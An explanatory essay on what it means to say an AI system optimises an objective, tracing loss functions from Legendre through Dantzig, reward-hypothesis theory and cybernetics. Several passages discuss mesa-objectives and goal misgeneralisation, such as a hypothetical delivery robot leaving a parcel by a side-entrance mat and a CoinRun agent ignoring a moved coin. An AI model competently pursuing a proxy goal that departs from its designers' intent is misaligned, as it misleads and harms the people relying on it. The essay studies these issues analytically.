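# What it means to say that an AI system optimises an objective, and what follows for its goals and its control

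## What an objective function is, and five things people mean by a system's objective

Machine learning is a way of making software without writing out the rules it will follow. Engineers write a program with adjustable numbers in it, choose a measure of how well the program does, and let a computer change the numbers until the measure stops improving. That measure is the objective function. Image classifiers, recommendation engines, game-playing agents and chat assistants are all made with some version of this procedure, and people often describe such a system by its objective, saying that it "optimises for" accuracy, engagement or reward.

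People draw large conclusions from that description. Some infer that a program trained to predict text can do no more than match its training data. Others infer that a program trained on reward will pursue reward at any cost, or that whoever writes the objective function controls the result. Part of the trouble is that "the objective" of a system can mean at least five different things.

### The vocabulary

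An objective function is a rule that gives each candidate solution a number, which a procedure then tries to minimise or maximise. Engineers call a function to be minimised a loss (or a cost), and it usually measures error on a set of examples. The name for a function to be maximised depends on the field. Economists speak of utility, a number that ranks outcomes by how much somebody prefers them. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving scores, engineers score the system's behaviour with a number called a reward and use it to adjust the system. A minus sign turns any loss into something to maximise, so it makes no important difference whether an objective is written to be minimised or maximised.

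The adjustable numbers are the parameters, and each setting of them is one candidate solution. Training is the phase in which a procedure changes the parameters, and deployment is the phase in which people use the finished system, usually with its parameters fixed. A policy is the mapping from situations to actions that a trained system carries out. Objective functions are part of the idea of training. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) distinguishes learning from other kinds of change in a system by its improvement of performance as measured by an objective function.

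Engineers also keep some examples out of training and judge the program on this test data, because a program could memorise every training example and still do badly on new ones (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*, university lecture notes).

### Fitting a line

Suppose an engineer has two data points, (1, 2) and (2, 3), and wants a program that returns y for any x. She settles on the form y = θx, a straight line through the origin, which leaves one parameter, θ. At the first point the program is off by θ − 2 and at the second by 2θ − 3. She squares the two errors and adds them:

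L(θ) = (θ − 2)² + (2θ − 3)² = 5(θ − 1.6)² + 0.20

The right-hand form shows that the loss is lowest at θ = 1.6, where it equals 0.20. The loss cannot reach zero because no line through the origin passes through both points.

With millions of parameters, nobody can read off the minimum like this, so engineers search for it by gradient descent. Hanada compares this to someone in the dark who finds low ground by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. In our example, the slope of the loss at θ is 10θ − 16. Each step multiplies the slope at the current θ by a small step size and subtracts the result from θ. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.05, the search runs as follows.

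| Step | θ | Slope of the loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −16 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −8 | 3.40 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.4 | −2 | 0.40 |

Each step halves the remaining distance to 1.6. The step size matters a good deal: at 0.2 the search would jump between 0 and 3.2 for ever. And on a bumpier loss than this one, as Hanada warns, gradient descent finds only a local low point, which may or may not be the lowest there is. (His own squared loss carries a factor of one half in front, which changes the height of the curve and leaves the minimum where it was.)

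The engineer then ships the program, which takes x and returns 1.6x. Given 3, it returns 4.8. The program contains no loss, no data points and no slope. If the true value at x = 3 turns out to be 10, it will still return 4.8, because nothing in it detects or reduces errors. Someone who received only the program could not work out which loss produced it, because (θ − 1.6)² and many other functions have their minimum in the same place.

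### Text predictors and reward-trained agents

A text predictor is built the same way, but with a far more flexible formula in place of the line. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, has 175 billion parameters according to Hanada. The input is a stretch of text, and the output is a probability for every word in the vocabulary (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word). Existing text supplies the right answers, since it shows which word actually came next. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word, added up over the training text. A word contributes 0.69 if the model gave it one chance in two, and 4.61 if it gave it one in a hundred. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to reduce the total. In deployment there is no next word to check against. The program computes its probabilities, picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats. A model with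 a low loss also may not do what users want. Hanada points out that a pure predictor given a question may continue with more questions of the same kind.

A reward-trained agent learns from scores rather than from right answers it can copy. Engineers let the policy act, in a game or a simulated street, and a scoring rule turns what happens into rewards. They then adjust the parameters to make actions that went with higher reward more probable. The details of this update rule bear on whether such a system comes to want reward. The quantity to maximise is usually the expected return, the total reward that the policy collects on average. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, cites an Atari-playing agent from DeepMind. People specified screen pixels as its input and cumulative reward as its objective, and the agent found the strategy of boring a tunnel by itself. Here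 too, once training has ended, the system's actions no longer depend on the objective that selected it, as Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

Chat assistants go through both kinds of training. According to Hanada, OpenAI built ChatGPT by starting with a text predictor, training it further on conversations written by people, and then training it on reward derived from human judgements of its answers. The later stages are called post-training. "The training objective" of such a system is therefore a series of objectives.

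### Five senses of "objective"

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish four things: what the programmers intend, the objective used in training (their "base objective"), an objective that the trained system may itself contain and use (the "mesa-objective"), and the objective its behaviour appears to serve (the "behavioral objective"). Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the training criterion from the objective that describes deployed behaviour, and add the instruction someone gives the system in use. Together the two lists give five senses, and a hypothetical delivery robot can have five objectives at once, one in each sense and all different.

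| Sense | Definition | The robot's case |
|---|---|---|
| Intended objective | What the designers wanted the system to achieve | Parcels reach the people who ordered them, undamaged, and nobody trips over the robot |
| Training objective | The loss or reward that engineers used to adjust the parameters | In a simulator, 10 points for stopping within a metre of the front door at the right address, minus 1 point per minute |
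| Assigned goal | A task that someone gives the finished system in its instructions | "Take this parcel to 14 Mill Lane before noon" |
| Represented objective | A goal or score encoded inside the system that it uses to choose actions | A score for each candidate route: few minutes, ending on a doormat at the address |
| Fitted objective | A function that an observer finds to describe or predict the behaviour well | "Take the shortest route that avoids hills", which a technician derives from a week of movement logs |

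Every front door in the simulator had a mat in front of it, so a route planner that looked for mats earned as many points as one that looked for doors. At 14 Mill Lane the front step is bare, and the only mat lies at a side entrance by the bins. The robot leaves the parcel there at 11.40. This fully satisfies the represented objective, but it would not have earned the 10 points under the training rule. It also meets the dispatcher's request, which was only for delivery to Mill Lane before noon, although the customer cannot find her parcel. The technician's formula predicted the whole route correctly, even though the planner contains nothing about hills. The planner counts minutes, and hills slow the robot down.

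Hubinger and colleagues give a simpler version of the same case. An agent learns to solve mazes in which every door is red, and it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In those mazes, reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward, so we can tell which the agent learned to do only by testing it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

Two of the gaps in the robot's case have names. Misspecification is a gap between the intended objective and the training objective. Here, the points do not account for damaged parcels or people on the pavement. Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. The robot could easily have reached the bare front step,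 so its pursuit of the mat counts as goal misgeneralisation. If it had been unable to climb the step, the fault would have been a lack of ability, which needs a different remedy. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) finds that the safety literature mainly uses these two gaps to explain how systems come to have unwanted goals.

A system may have no represented objective. The line program has none, and the robot has one only because the example stipulates one. According to Hubinger and colleagues, whether a real neural network has one depends on its internal structure, specifically on whether it searches through options and ranks them by a score that it contains. Knowing the training objective does not tell us whether it does this.

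Fitted objectives have the opposite weakness, because one can be fitted to anything. Hubinger and colleagues remark that even a brick gets the maximum score on the function "1 if it does what it in fact does, 0 otherwise". Researchers can look for fitted objectives systematically by inverse reinforcement learning, which *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) describes as learning an objective function from observed behaviour. But even an informative fitted objective may not be the only one that fits. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines a "training-compatible goal set" as all the reward functions under which the trained agent's action was the best available in every situation it met in training. For an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards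 for reaching the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere in the level, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Language models have also been described in this way. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) includes a prompt that presents a model's answers from successive stages of training and asks for the distinct objectives that the model "appears to be optimizing for". Each objective must show a clear trend across the stages and be understandable to a typical person. The second requirement is sensible, but it means that the objectives attributed to the model depend partly on what is easy for readers to understand.

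European law uses the word "objective" for both the training objective and the fitted objective. The AI Act covers systems that work out how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives", a phrase that the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) repeat. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), the guidelines treat goals that a developer encodes directly as explicit, and goals that one may deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions as implicit. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, a critique from the Irish civil-liberties group ICCL, quotes a passage in which an explicit objective may take the form of "some cost function, a probability, or a cumulative reward". The guidelines separate a system's objectives from its "intended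 purpose", which concerns the setting in which people will use it. They also place the objectives inside the system, which is hard to reconcile with a program that computes 1.6x.

### Three claims in one picture

The objective-function picture is the view that one can tell what a learned system does, wants or is for from its training function. It contains three claims, and people who accept one often accept the others.

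1. The system meets its training objective.
2. The system has that objective as its goal.
3. Whoever sets the objective controls the system.

Claim one is about performance, and it is ambiguous unless we specify where the system is performing. Hanada imagines a set of training photographs in which several Siberian Huskies stand in snow. Gradient descent may settle on the rule "snow means dog", which lowers the loss on those photographs but will mislabel a cat in a snowy garden. Claim two is that the system internally represents an objective and that this objective matches the training objective. People easily move from the first claim to the second because "optimises" can describe both a system that scores highly and a system that aims at a high score. Two opposed arguments about AI depend on this step. One starts from a prediction loss and concludes that AI can only match its data, and the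 other starts from a reward and concludes that AI will stop at nothing to get it. Sienicki and Sienicki reject the step in general, arguing that a learned policy need not maximise its training criterion and that training with reward does not establish that a system maximises reward in use.

The line program shows that one of these claims can be true of a system when another is false. Claim one is true of it, since 1.6 is the best slope available. Claim two is false, because the program has no goals. Claim three is half true. The engineer's choice of loss does matter, since the best slope would have been 1.5 if she had added up the sizes of the errors without squaring them. But if her data had included the point (2, 5) instead of (2, 3), the same squared loss would have given 2.4, so in this case the person who supplies the data can change the result more than the person who writes the objective.

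Hilbert comes closest to asserting claim three. He holds that every machine-learning system begins with an objective function that a human specified before any learning took place, and that an unbroken chain of human intention connects that function to the output. But his conclusion is about legal responsibility, which he spreads over the people who set the objective, choose the data, deploy the system, write the prompts and oversee the results. He also calls the outputs "notoriously unpredictable". A person can be responsible for something he cannot control, as a dog's owner may be, so Hilbert could be right about who should pay for the damage even if claim three is false.

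## How machine learning came to be described through objective functions

For most of the history of objective functions, people wrote a function to state a problem they wanted to solve, then minimised it themselves with pen and paper. Talk of machines with objectives of their own came later, and entered machine learning mainly through reinforcement learning, which took part of its vocabulary from the study of animals.

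### Errors, losses and preferences

The squared loss that gave the line its slope of 1.6 goes back to 1805, when the French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre published it in a book on the orbits of comets. Astronomers had more observations of a comet than they needed to determine its orbit, and since every observation was slightly off, no orbit agreed with all of them. Legendre proposed choosing the orbit with the smallest sum of squared errors. Carl Friedrich Gauss, who said he had used the method since 1795, later defended it by comparing estimation to a game of chance in which the player can only lose, and loses more when the error is larger. He conceded that using the square of the error as the loss was arbitrary, and recommended it for its simplicity.

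Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed a general theory of losses in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). A statistician has to make a decision without knowing the true state of the world. Wald assigned a loss to every combination of state and decision, and defined the risk of a decision rule in a given state as its average loss.

A loss function alone does not determine which decision rule to use. Suppose an inspector tests one bulb from a crate and must then accept or reject the crate. Accepting a bad crate costs £100 and rejecting a good one costs £20. One bulb in twenty fails in a good crate, and two in five fail in a bad one. If she rejects only when the bulb fails, her risk, or average loss, is £1 with a good crate (0.05 × £20) and £60 with a bad one (0.6 × £100). If she rejects every crate, her risk is £20 with a good crate and £0 with a bad one. Rejecting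 every crate therefore has the better worst case (£20 against £60), a criterion to which Wald gave much attention. But if she knows that nine crates in ten are good, using the test is better, with an average loss of £6.90 against £18 for rejecting every crate.

Economists started from preferences and derived the number from them. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when one number per outcome can sum up a person's preferences among gambles. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate the answer as four conditions and illustrate them with an apple, a banana and some chocolate:

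- Completeness: she has a view on every pair of gambles, though the view may be indifference.
- Transitivity: her preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same coin with a banana on heads.
- Continuity: if she ranks the apple first and the chocolate last, some weighting of a coin between those two leaves her indifferent between the coin and a sure banana.

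Her preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Suppose the apple has a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0. If she is indifferent between the banana and a coin toss that gives her the apple 60 per cent of the time and the chocolate otherwise, the banana has a utility of 0.6. She need not calculate anything, because utility in this theorem is a fitted objective, an observer's summary of what she would choose.

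### Planning without an objective at the Pentagon

In 1946 George Dantzig had just finished his doctorate in mathematics and was looking for a university post. His colleagues at the Pentagon, hoping to keep him, challenged him to find a faster way to compute the Air Force's schedules for deployment, training and supply. In *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, Dantzig (1981) recalls that he modelled the Air Force's possible activities and the resources each would use, and that "initially there was no objective function". Practical planners did not state goals because they had no way to compute which plan served a goal best.

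He illustrates the difficulty with the problem of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs. Dantzig (2002), in *Linear Programming*, a later telling, gives a benefit v(i, j) to putting man i in job j. Let x(i, j) be 1 if man i gets job j and 0 if he does not. The problem is then to

maximise the sum of v(i, j) · x(i, j) over all men and jobs,

with exactly one job for each man and one man for each job. That makes 4,900 variables and only 140 restrictions, but the number of possible assignments is 70 × 69 × 68 and so on down to 1, which exceeds 10¹⁰⁰. A computer that had checked a billion assignments a second since the big bang would still be nowhere near the end.

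So those in charge cut the choice down by decree. They issued ad hoc ground rules, on the strength of what Dantzig calls, in quotation marks, their "experience" and "mature judgment", and the planners worked within them. By mid-1947 he had decided to discard the ground rules and put an explicit objective function in their place. In modern notation the problem became

minimise c·x, subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0,

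where x lists how much of each activity to carry out, c holds the cost of one unit of each, and A and b state what the activities use and what is available. This is linear programming ("program" was the military's word for a plan). In June 1947 Dantzig visited the economist Tjalling Koopmans, expecting that economists already knew how to solve such problems. They didn't, and that summer he proposed the simplex method.

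The plans that satisfy the restrictions form a many-sided solid, and if there is a best plan, one of the corners is a best plan. The method starts at a corner, moves along an edge to a better neighbouring corner, and stops when no neighbour is better. Because the objective and the restrictions are linear, it cannot get stuck at a point that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, as gradient descent can. When Dantzig first presented the method to economists, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that the world is nonlinear. Von Neumann replied that people whose problem satisfied the axioms should use the method, and that others should not. Dantzig later agreed with Hotelling about the world, but linear inequalities turned out to approximate most of what planners met in practice.

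Dantzig's former student Cottle (2024), in *George B. Dantzig*, warns against crediting him with the concept of an objective function. Dantzig's advance was to bring it into military planning. Cottle also mentions two Jesuit priests, Roger Joseph Boscovich and Christopher Maire, who in 1757 published a way of fitting data that minimises the sum of the absolute errors. Their procedure is equivalent to a variant of the simplex method. Dantzig's own evidence of novelty comes from a narrower field, the study of systems of linear inequalities. A 1936 thesis cited only 42 papers on the subject, and by his account none mentioned an objective function.

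### Dantzig's diet

Dantzig (1990) recounts in *The Diet Problem* that the first large test of the simplex method was a search for the cheapest adequate diet. The economist George Stigler had already found, by ingenious guesswork, a diet that cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. In the autumn of 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days applying the method to Stigler's data, a system of nine equations in 77 unknowns, and found the true minimum of $39.69.

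A few years later Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let an IBM 701 computer at the RAND Corporation, his new employer, choose his meals. He no longer cared about cost, so he needed another objective. He reasoned that people on diets are always hungry, so the program should maximise the feeling of being full. He measured this as the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it, entered data on more than 500 foods, and kept the total under 1,500 calories a day.

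The first optimal diet was odd but conceivable, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water content, so all of it counted towards fullness. He decided that vinegar was not a food. The next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor said that most people had enough sense not to consume too much. Dantzig capped bouillon at three cubes a day, which by his account is how upper bounds on variables came into linear programming. The next diet included two pounds of bran a day, and after he capped bran, the one that followed included two pounds of blackstrap molasses. His wife Anne then put him on her own diet, which borrowed some ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost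 22 pounds.

The vinegar appeared because of a bad entry in the data, and the bouillon because the limit on it was so obvious that nobody had written it down. When Dantzig capped one food, the optimum moved to the next food that scored well, and it is unclear how many caps he would have needed to get an edible menu. Each time, the IBM 701 had correctly solved the problem as he had stated it, but that problem differed from the one he needed to solve. Nobody took the results to mean that the computer wanted these foods.

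### Optimising the program

Dantzig's computer produced one plan per run. In machine learning, the optimisation produces a program, which then gives answers of its own.

In 1960 Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff at Stanford described a device that learned to classify simple patterns by adjusting a set of weights. After each example, their rule compares the output with the right answer and changes every weight by the product of a step size, the error and that weight's input. On the two points from the line example, (1, 2) and (2, 3), with θ starting at 0 and a step size of 0.1, the first point gives an error of 2 and moves θ to 0.2. The second gives an error of 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 and moves θ to 0.72. If the two points keep taking turns, θ eventually alternates between about 1.57 and 1.61, close to the least-squares answer of 1.6. In an early version, a person did the optimising by setting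 a pattern on a panel of switches, reading the error from a meter and turning the knobs by hand.

A low error on old examples is useful only if it carries over to new ones. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, working in Moscow from the 1960s, made this into a mathematical question. Write L for the loss on one example and f for the program. What the engineer cares about is the risk, the average loss over all the examples that the world might supply:

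R(f) = E[L(y, f(x))]

She cannot compute it, because she doesn't know how often each example will turn up. She can compute the empirical risk, the average over the n examples that she has:

R_emp(f) = (1/n) · [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the f that makes the second quantity smallest, in the hope that the first will also be small. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that this hope is justified when the family of candidate programs is not too flexible for the number of examples and the new examples come from the same source as the old ones. The second condition did not hold for the delivery robot's doormats. In this theory, the function the computer minimises is a stand-in for the one the engineer cares about, even if she has chosen her loss perfectly.

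Networks with several layers posed a further problem, because it is hard to tell which of thousands of inner weights caused a wrong output. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a solution called backpropagation, which others had derived earlier. The procedure works out how the final error changes with the last layer's outputs, then uses the chain rule of calculus to work back one layer at a time until it has a slope for every weight. Gradient descent uses these slopes to adjust the weights. Engineers could now keep the same network and procedure and swap in another objective, as long as it had slopes to follow. This is probably one reason people came to describe systems by their objectives, since the objective was often what distinguished one project from another.

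### The objective becomes the agent's goal

Reinforcement learning has two main ancestors, and they differ over whose objective it is. One is the mathematics of planning over time. In the 1950s Richard Bellman, also at RAND, studied problems in which each decision changes the choices available later. His method, dynamic programming, starts from the observation that if the quickest road from Leeds to London runs through Leicester, the stretch from Leicester must be the quickest road from there. If V(s) is the best total that anyone can still earn from situation s, then

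V(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of r(s, a) + V(s′)

where r(s, a) is what the action earns at once and s′ is the situation it leads to. Working backwards from the end gives the best action in every situation, which Bellman called an optimal policy. The earnings in these problems belong to the planner.

Reinforcement learning's other source is the psychology of animal learning, in which an animal such as a rat receives food as a reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, first published in 1998, combines the two sources and set the field's vocabulary. It describes the agent's goal as maximising the total reward it receives and, in the same chapter, describes reward as the designer's means of telling the agent what to achieve. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) traces this use of "goal" to the way people talk about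 human and animal motivation, calls it limiting, and observes that the word "lives a conflicted life" in the field. If Dantzig had trained a reinforcement learner on his measure of fullness, a reader of the textbook could have called dry weight the agent's goal, although he gave the same measure to the IBM 701.

Sutton turned the usage into a general claim, the reward hypothesis, which Taha dates to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. This need not mean that there is a goal inside the machine. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on a short essay Sutton wrote in 2016, Sutton thinks that whether a system has a goal depends partly on whether an observer finds it useful to think of the system that way. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview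 of the field, introduces reward as something the user defines to encourage a desired behaviour, and adds that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

The idea that a machine can have a purpose predates the textbooks. In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Julian Bigelow and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, argued that feedback can make a machine purposeful. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener considered machines that act too fast for people to intervene. Anyone who uses one, he wrote, had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples is a machine that learns strategy from war games. If the scoring does not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country. Dantzig's measure of fullness was also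 badly flawed, but it did no harm because he read the menu before he ate.

Stuart Russell took up Wiener's warning and called the approach it criticised the "standard model" of AI, in which people build a machine that is good at achieving objectives and then supply the objective. He uses the term in *Human Compatible* (2019) and in the 2020 edition of the AI textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. The textbook identifies the same model in control theory, where a controller minimises a cost, in operations research, where a policy maximises a sum of rewards, in statistics, where a decision rule minimises a loss, and in economics, where a decision maker maximises utility. The list is accurate about the mathematics, but it groups together cases that differ in whose objective is being optimised. Wald's loss belonged to the statistician rather than the decision rule, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's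 utility belongs to the person who has the preferences. Russell named the model in order to reject it, in favour of machines that remain uncertain about what people want. His criticism is strongest where a machine does search for ways to reach a stated objective, as a route planner does. Whether it also applies to a trained network depends on what training puts into the network, which the standard model takes for granted.

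### Can reward express every goal?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes a bolder claim. It proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can all be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, argues for vector rewards, which use separate numbers for separate aims. Other researchers returned to the older hypothesis and asked for proof.

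*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she sets. Alice must use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened before. The paper proves that such rewards cannot express some tasks. For example, Alice cannot use one to tell Bob to pick any direction he likes on a grid and always move that way.

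A smaller example of theirs shows why, if one puts it in terms of buttons. Bob goes back and forth between two rooms and presses the left or the right button in each. Alice wants him to press different buttons in the two rooms, and doesn't mind which he presses where. The value V of a policy is whatever Bob earns in the first room plus whatever he earns in the second, so

V(left, right) + V(right, left) = V(left, left) + V(right, right)

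because both sides add up the same four amounts. If the two policies on the left-hand side have the highest value possible, the two on the right-hand side must have it too. Alice can't make only the policies she wants come out best.

Abel and colleagues found such tasks under nearly all the conditions they tried. They drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each data point, in worlds that mostly had four situations and three actions, and checked whether a reward could express each set. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer sets a reward could express. The researchers also provide an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, but it requires a complete description of the environment. Alice needs to know that environment well, because a task may have a suitable reward in each of two worlds but no single reward that works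 in both.

The button task becomes possible if the reward can depend on what Bob pressed last. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that the task can be expressed with "reward machines", which keep track of earlier events, or with a logical language for conditions on sequences of events. The logical language, however, cannot express some orderings of policies that plain Markov reward can. Using several rewards at once also helps. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), for any set of acceptable policies that involve no chance, some combination of rewards can pick out that set.

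Whether the reward hypothesis is true depends largely on what counts as a goal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that it is true if the goal is one particular policy, because the designer can give a reward of +1 for every action that policy would take and −1 for every other action. But a designer who can write that reward already knows what the policy would do and has little need for a learner.

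Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between possible histories, or between gambles over histories, and set out to find exactly when the hypothesis holds. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions are enough if the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it, since the reward can then simply be the change in utility that the step brings. A Markov reward requires a fifth condition. In its simplest form, it applies to someone who faces two possible futures with equal probability and learns that an extra step will delay one of them. She must not care which one it delays. With all five conditions in place, the utility of a history that starts with step t and continues with h is

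u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where r is the reward and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 on whatever comes later. The hypothesis holds for Markov rewards if and only if the goal satisfies all five conditions. Alice's button task fails the fifth.

Goals with safety limits can violate an earlier axiom, independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants as much profit as possible with an average of at most one accident a year. Plan A earns £1 million with no accidents, and plan B earns £3 million with two. The firm prefers A because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the firm carries out its chosen plan or closes for the year, with no earnings and no accidents. A then averages £0.5 million and no accidents, while B averages £1.5 million and one accident. B is now within the limit, so the firm prefers it, a reversal that independence forbids. Bowling and colleagues make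 the same point about constrained problems in general. One may conclude that such goals are irrational, or that some sensible goals do not fit into a single reward. It is ordinary for a firm to want a limit on average accidents, and the theorem cannot settle whether the firm should want something else.

Completeness is open to a similar doubt, since a person may have no view on how much justice a given amount of mercy is worth. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode a goal only if the goal involves no such incomparable values. It also rewords the reward hypothesis to concern any goal "that a designer might conceive of", which treats the objective as the designer's. Bowling and colleagues prove their theorem first for an agent that has the preferences itself and then for a designer who has them on a separate agent's behalf. Both versions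 establish which goals a reward can express, but not whether an agent trained on the reward acquires the goal.

### Which problems suit optimisation?

*The Irrational Decision* (2026), by the Berkeley computer scientist Benjamin Recht, follows these tools from the 1940s into economics, medicine and public policy. In his abstract for a talk on the book, UChicago CS's *The Irrational Decision* (2026), Recht says that automated decision systems do well where there are "clear rules and measurable goals", and that elsewhere their results range from brittle to absurd. He gives the microchip as a success. Engineers agreed to build chips from standard parts, which turned the layout into a problem that a computer could optimise. Optimising a diet for cost worked less well. He says in BCG Henderson Institute's *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht* that the cheapest adequate diet came down to flour,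 navy beans, cabbage and evaporated milk, and "you wouldn't call that a diet".

Political choices are harder still, because people disagree about what to optimise. Henry Farrell's review, *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, gives the example of a town that can afford a playground or a fire station but not both, and quotes Recht's remark that "we can't optimize a trade-off". Dantzig's method does optimise a trade-off once somebody has fixed the weights, so the remark is too strong if taken literally. Recht's better point is that choosing the weights is the political decision, which an optimiser cannot make. The machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho agrees in *The Irrational Decision by Recht*, and admits that he and his colleagues often fool themselves by declaring an incorrect proxy to be the perfect objective.

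Recht also explains why computers so often seem to beat people. A contest between them needs a task with clear outcomes and good data, and those are the tasks a computer can learn. The contests therefore leave out most of what computers do badly.

Dan Davies replies in his own review, *everything is a nail, or at least it ought to be*, that a man whose only tool is a hammer is very sensible to go round his problems and see whether hammering would improve any of them. Farrell, who admires the book, gives Davies some support by granting that there is no satisfactory way to tell which problems machine learning can solve, short of building something that works. Recht says that nobody knows how to turn "good driver" into a clean statistical outcome, and Farrell replies that engineers have nevertheless made self-driving cars work in more and more places. Trying the tool is a good way to find its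 limits when a failure wastes no more than a cup of brine, but a failure in a car or one of Wiener's unstoppable machines can do serious harm.

Language models complicate Recht's criterion. Their first training objective, the probability of the next word, is clear and measurable, but people use the resulting systems for tasks with no agreed measure of success, such as drafting letters and giving advice. Training on a measurable loss can therefore produce a program that is useful for such tasks, but the loss does not measure how good the program's advice is.

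## When it is correct to say that a system optimises something

A ball on a hillside rolls down and comes to rest in a dip, where its potential energy is lower than anywhere nearby. Physicists say that the ball minimises its potential energy, and nobody takes this to mean that the ball is trying to. With a thermostat, an animal or a trained network it is harder to know how much the same phrase means. Someone who says that a system optimises something may be making any of three claims:

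- One can describe its behaviour as optimising.
- A process of optimisation produced it.
- The system itself optimises.

Optimisation produced the program that returns 1.6x, but the program does not optimise anything itself. A product of optimisation can also be an optimiser, and Evan Hubinger discusses this case on the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021).

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, had tried to say what would make the third claim true, and wanted a definition that engineers could check against a program's code before running it. *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (Filan, 2018) gives two counterexamples to an obvious definition, which he traces to several earlier proposals. Under this definition, a system optimises a function to the extent that the function's value is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or behaved at random. Water stays in a bottle far more reliably with the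 cap on, but the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose. Filan's bank balance is much higher than it would be without his liver, because he would be dead and earning nothing, but it would be absurd to conclude that his liver is optimising his bank balance.

Filan argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that the comparison also fails in the other direction. If an office has two thermostats, and the second takes over when the first breaks, removing the first makes no difference to the temperature, even though the first was running the heating.

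### Purpose as negative feedback

An older answer came from research during the Second World War. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between how things are and how they should be.

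In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) consider only an object's inputs and outputs and deliberately ignore its structure. They call behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, and they use negative feedback to make the idea precise. In negative feedback, the object's distance from the goal at each moment controls what it does next and reduces any movement that would carry it past the goal.

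A torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose of its own. A clock does not, because it has no final condition to reach, and neither does a gun, which someone can use for a purpose or fire at random. If feedback makes a machine overcorrect, the machine will swing more and more widely around its target, much as some patients with damage to the cerebellum spill a glass of water before it reaches their mouths.

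A thermostat with its heater is a standard case of negative feedback, but the ball is not, because it supplies no energy and nothing corrects its course. The account also covers the liver, which releases sugar when the blood has too little and stores it when there is too much, but receives no signals from the bank. By the same reasoning, an animal can have the purpose of reaching food without that of leaving many descendants, because no running count of its descendants guides its behaviour.

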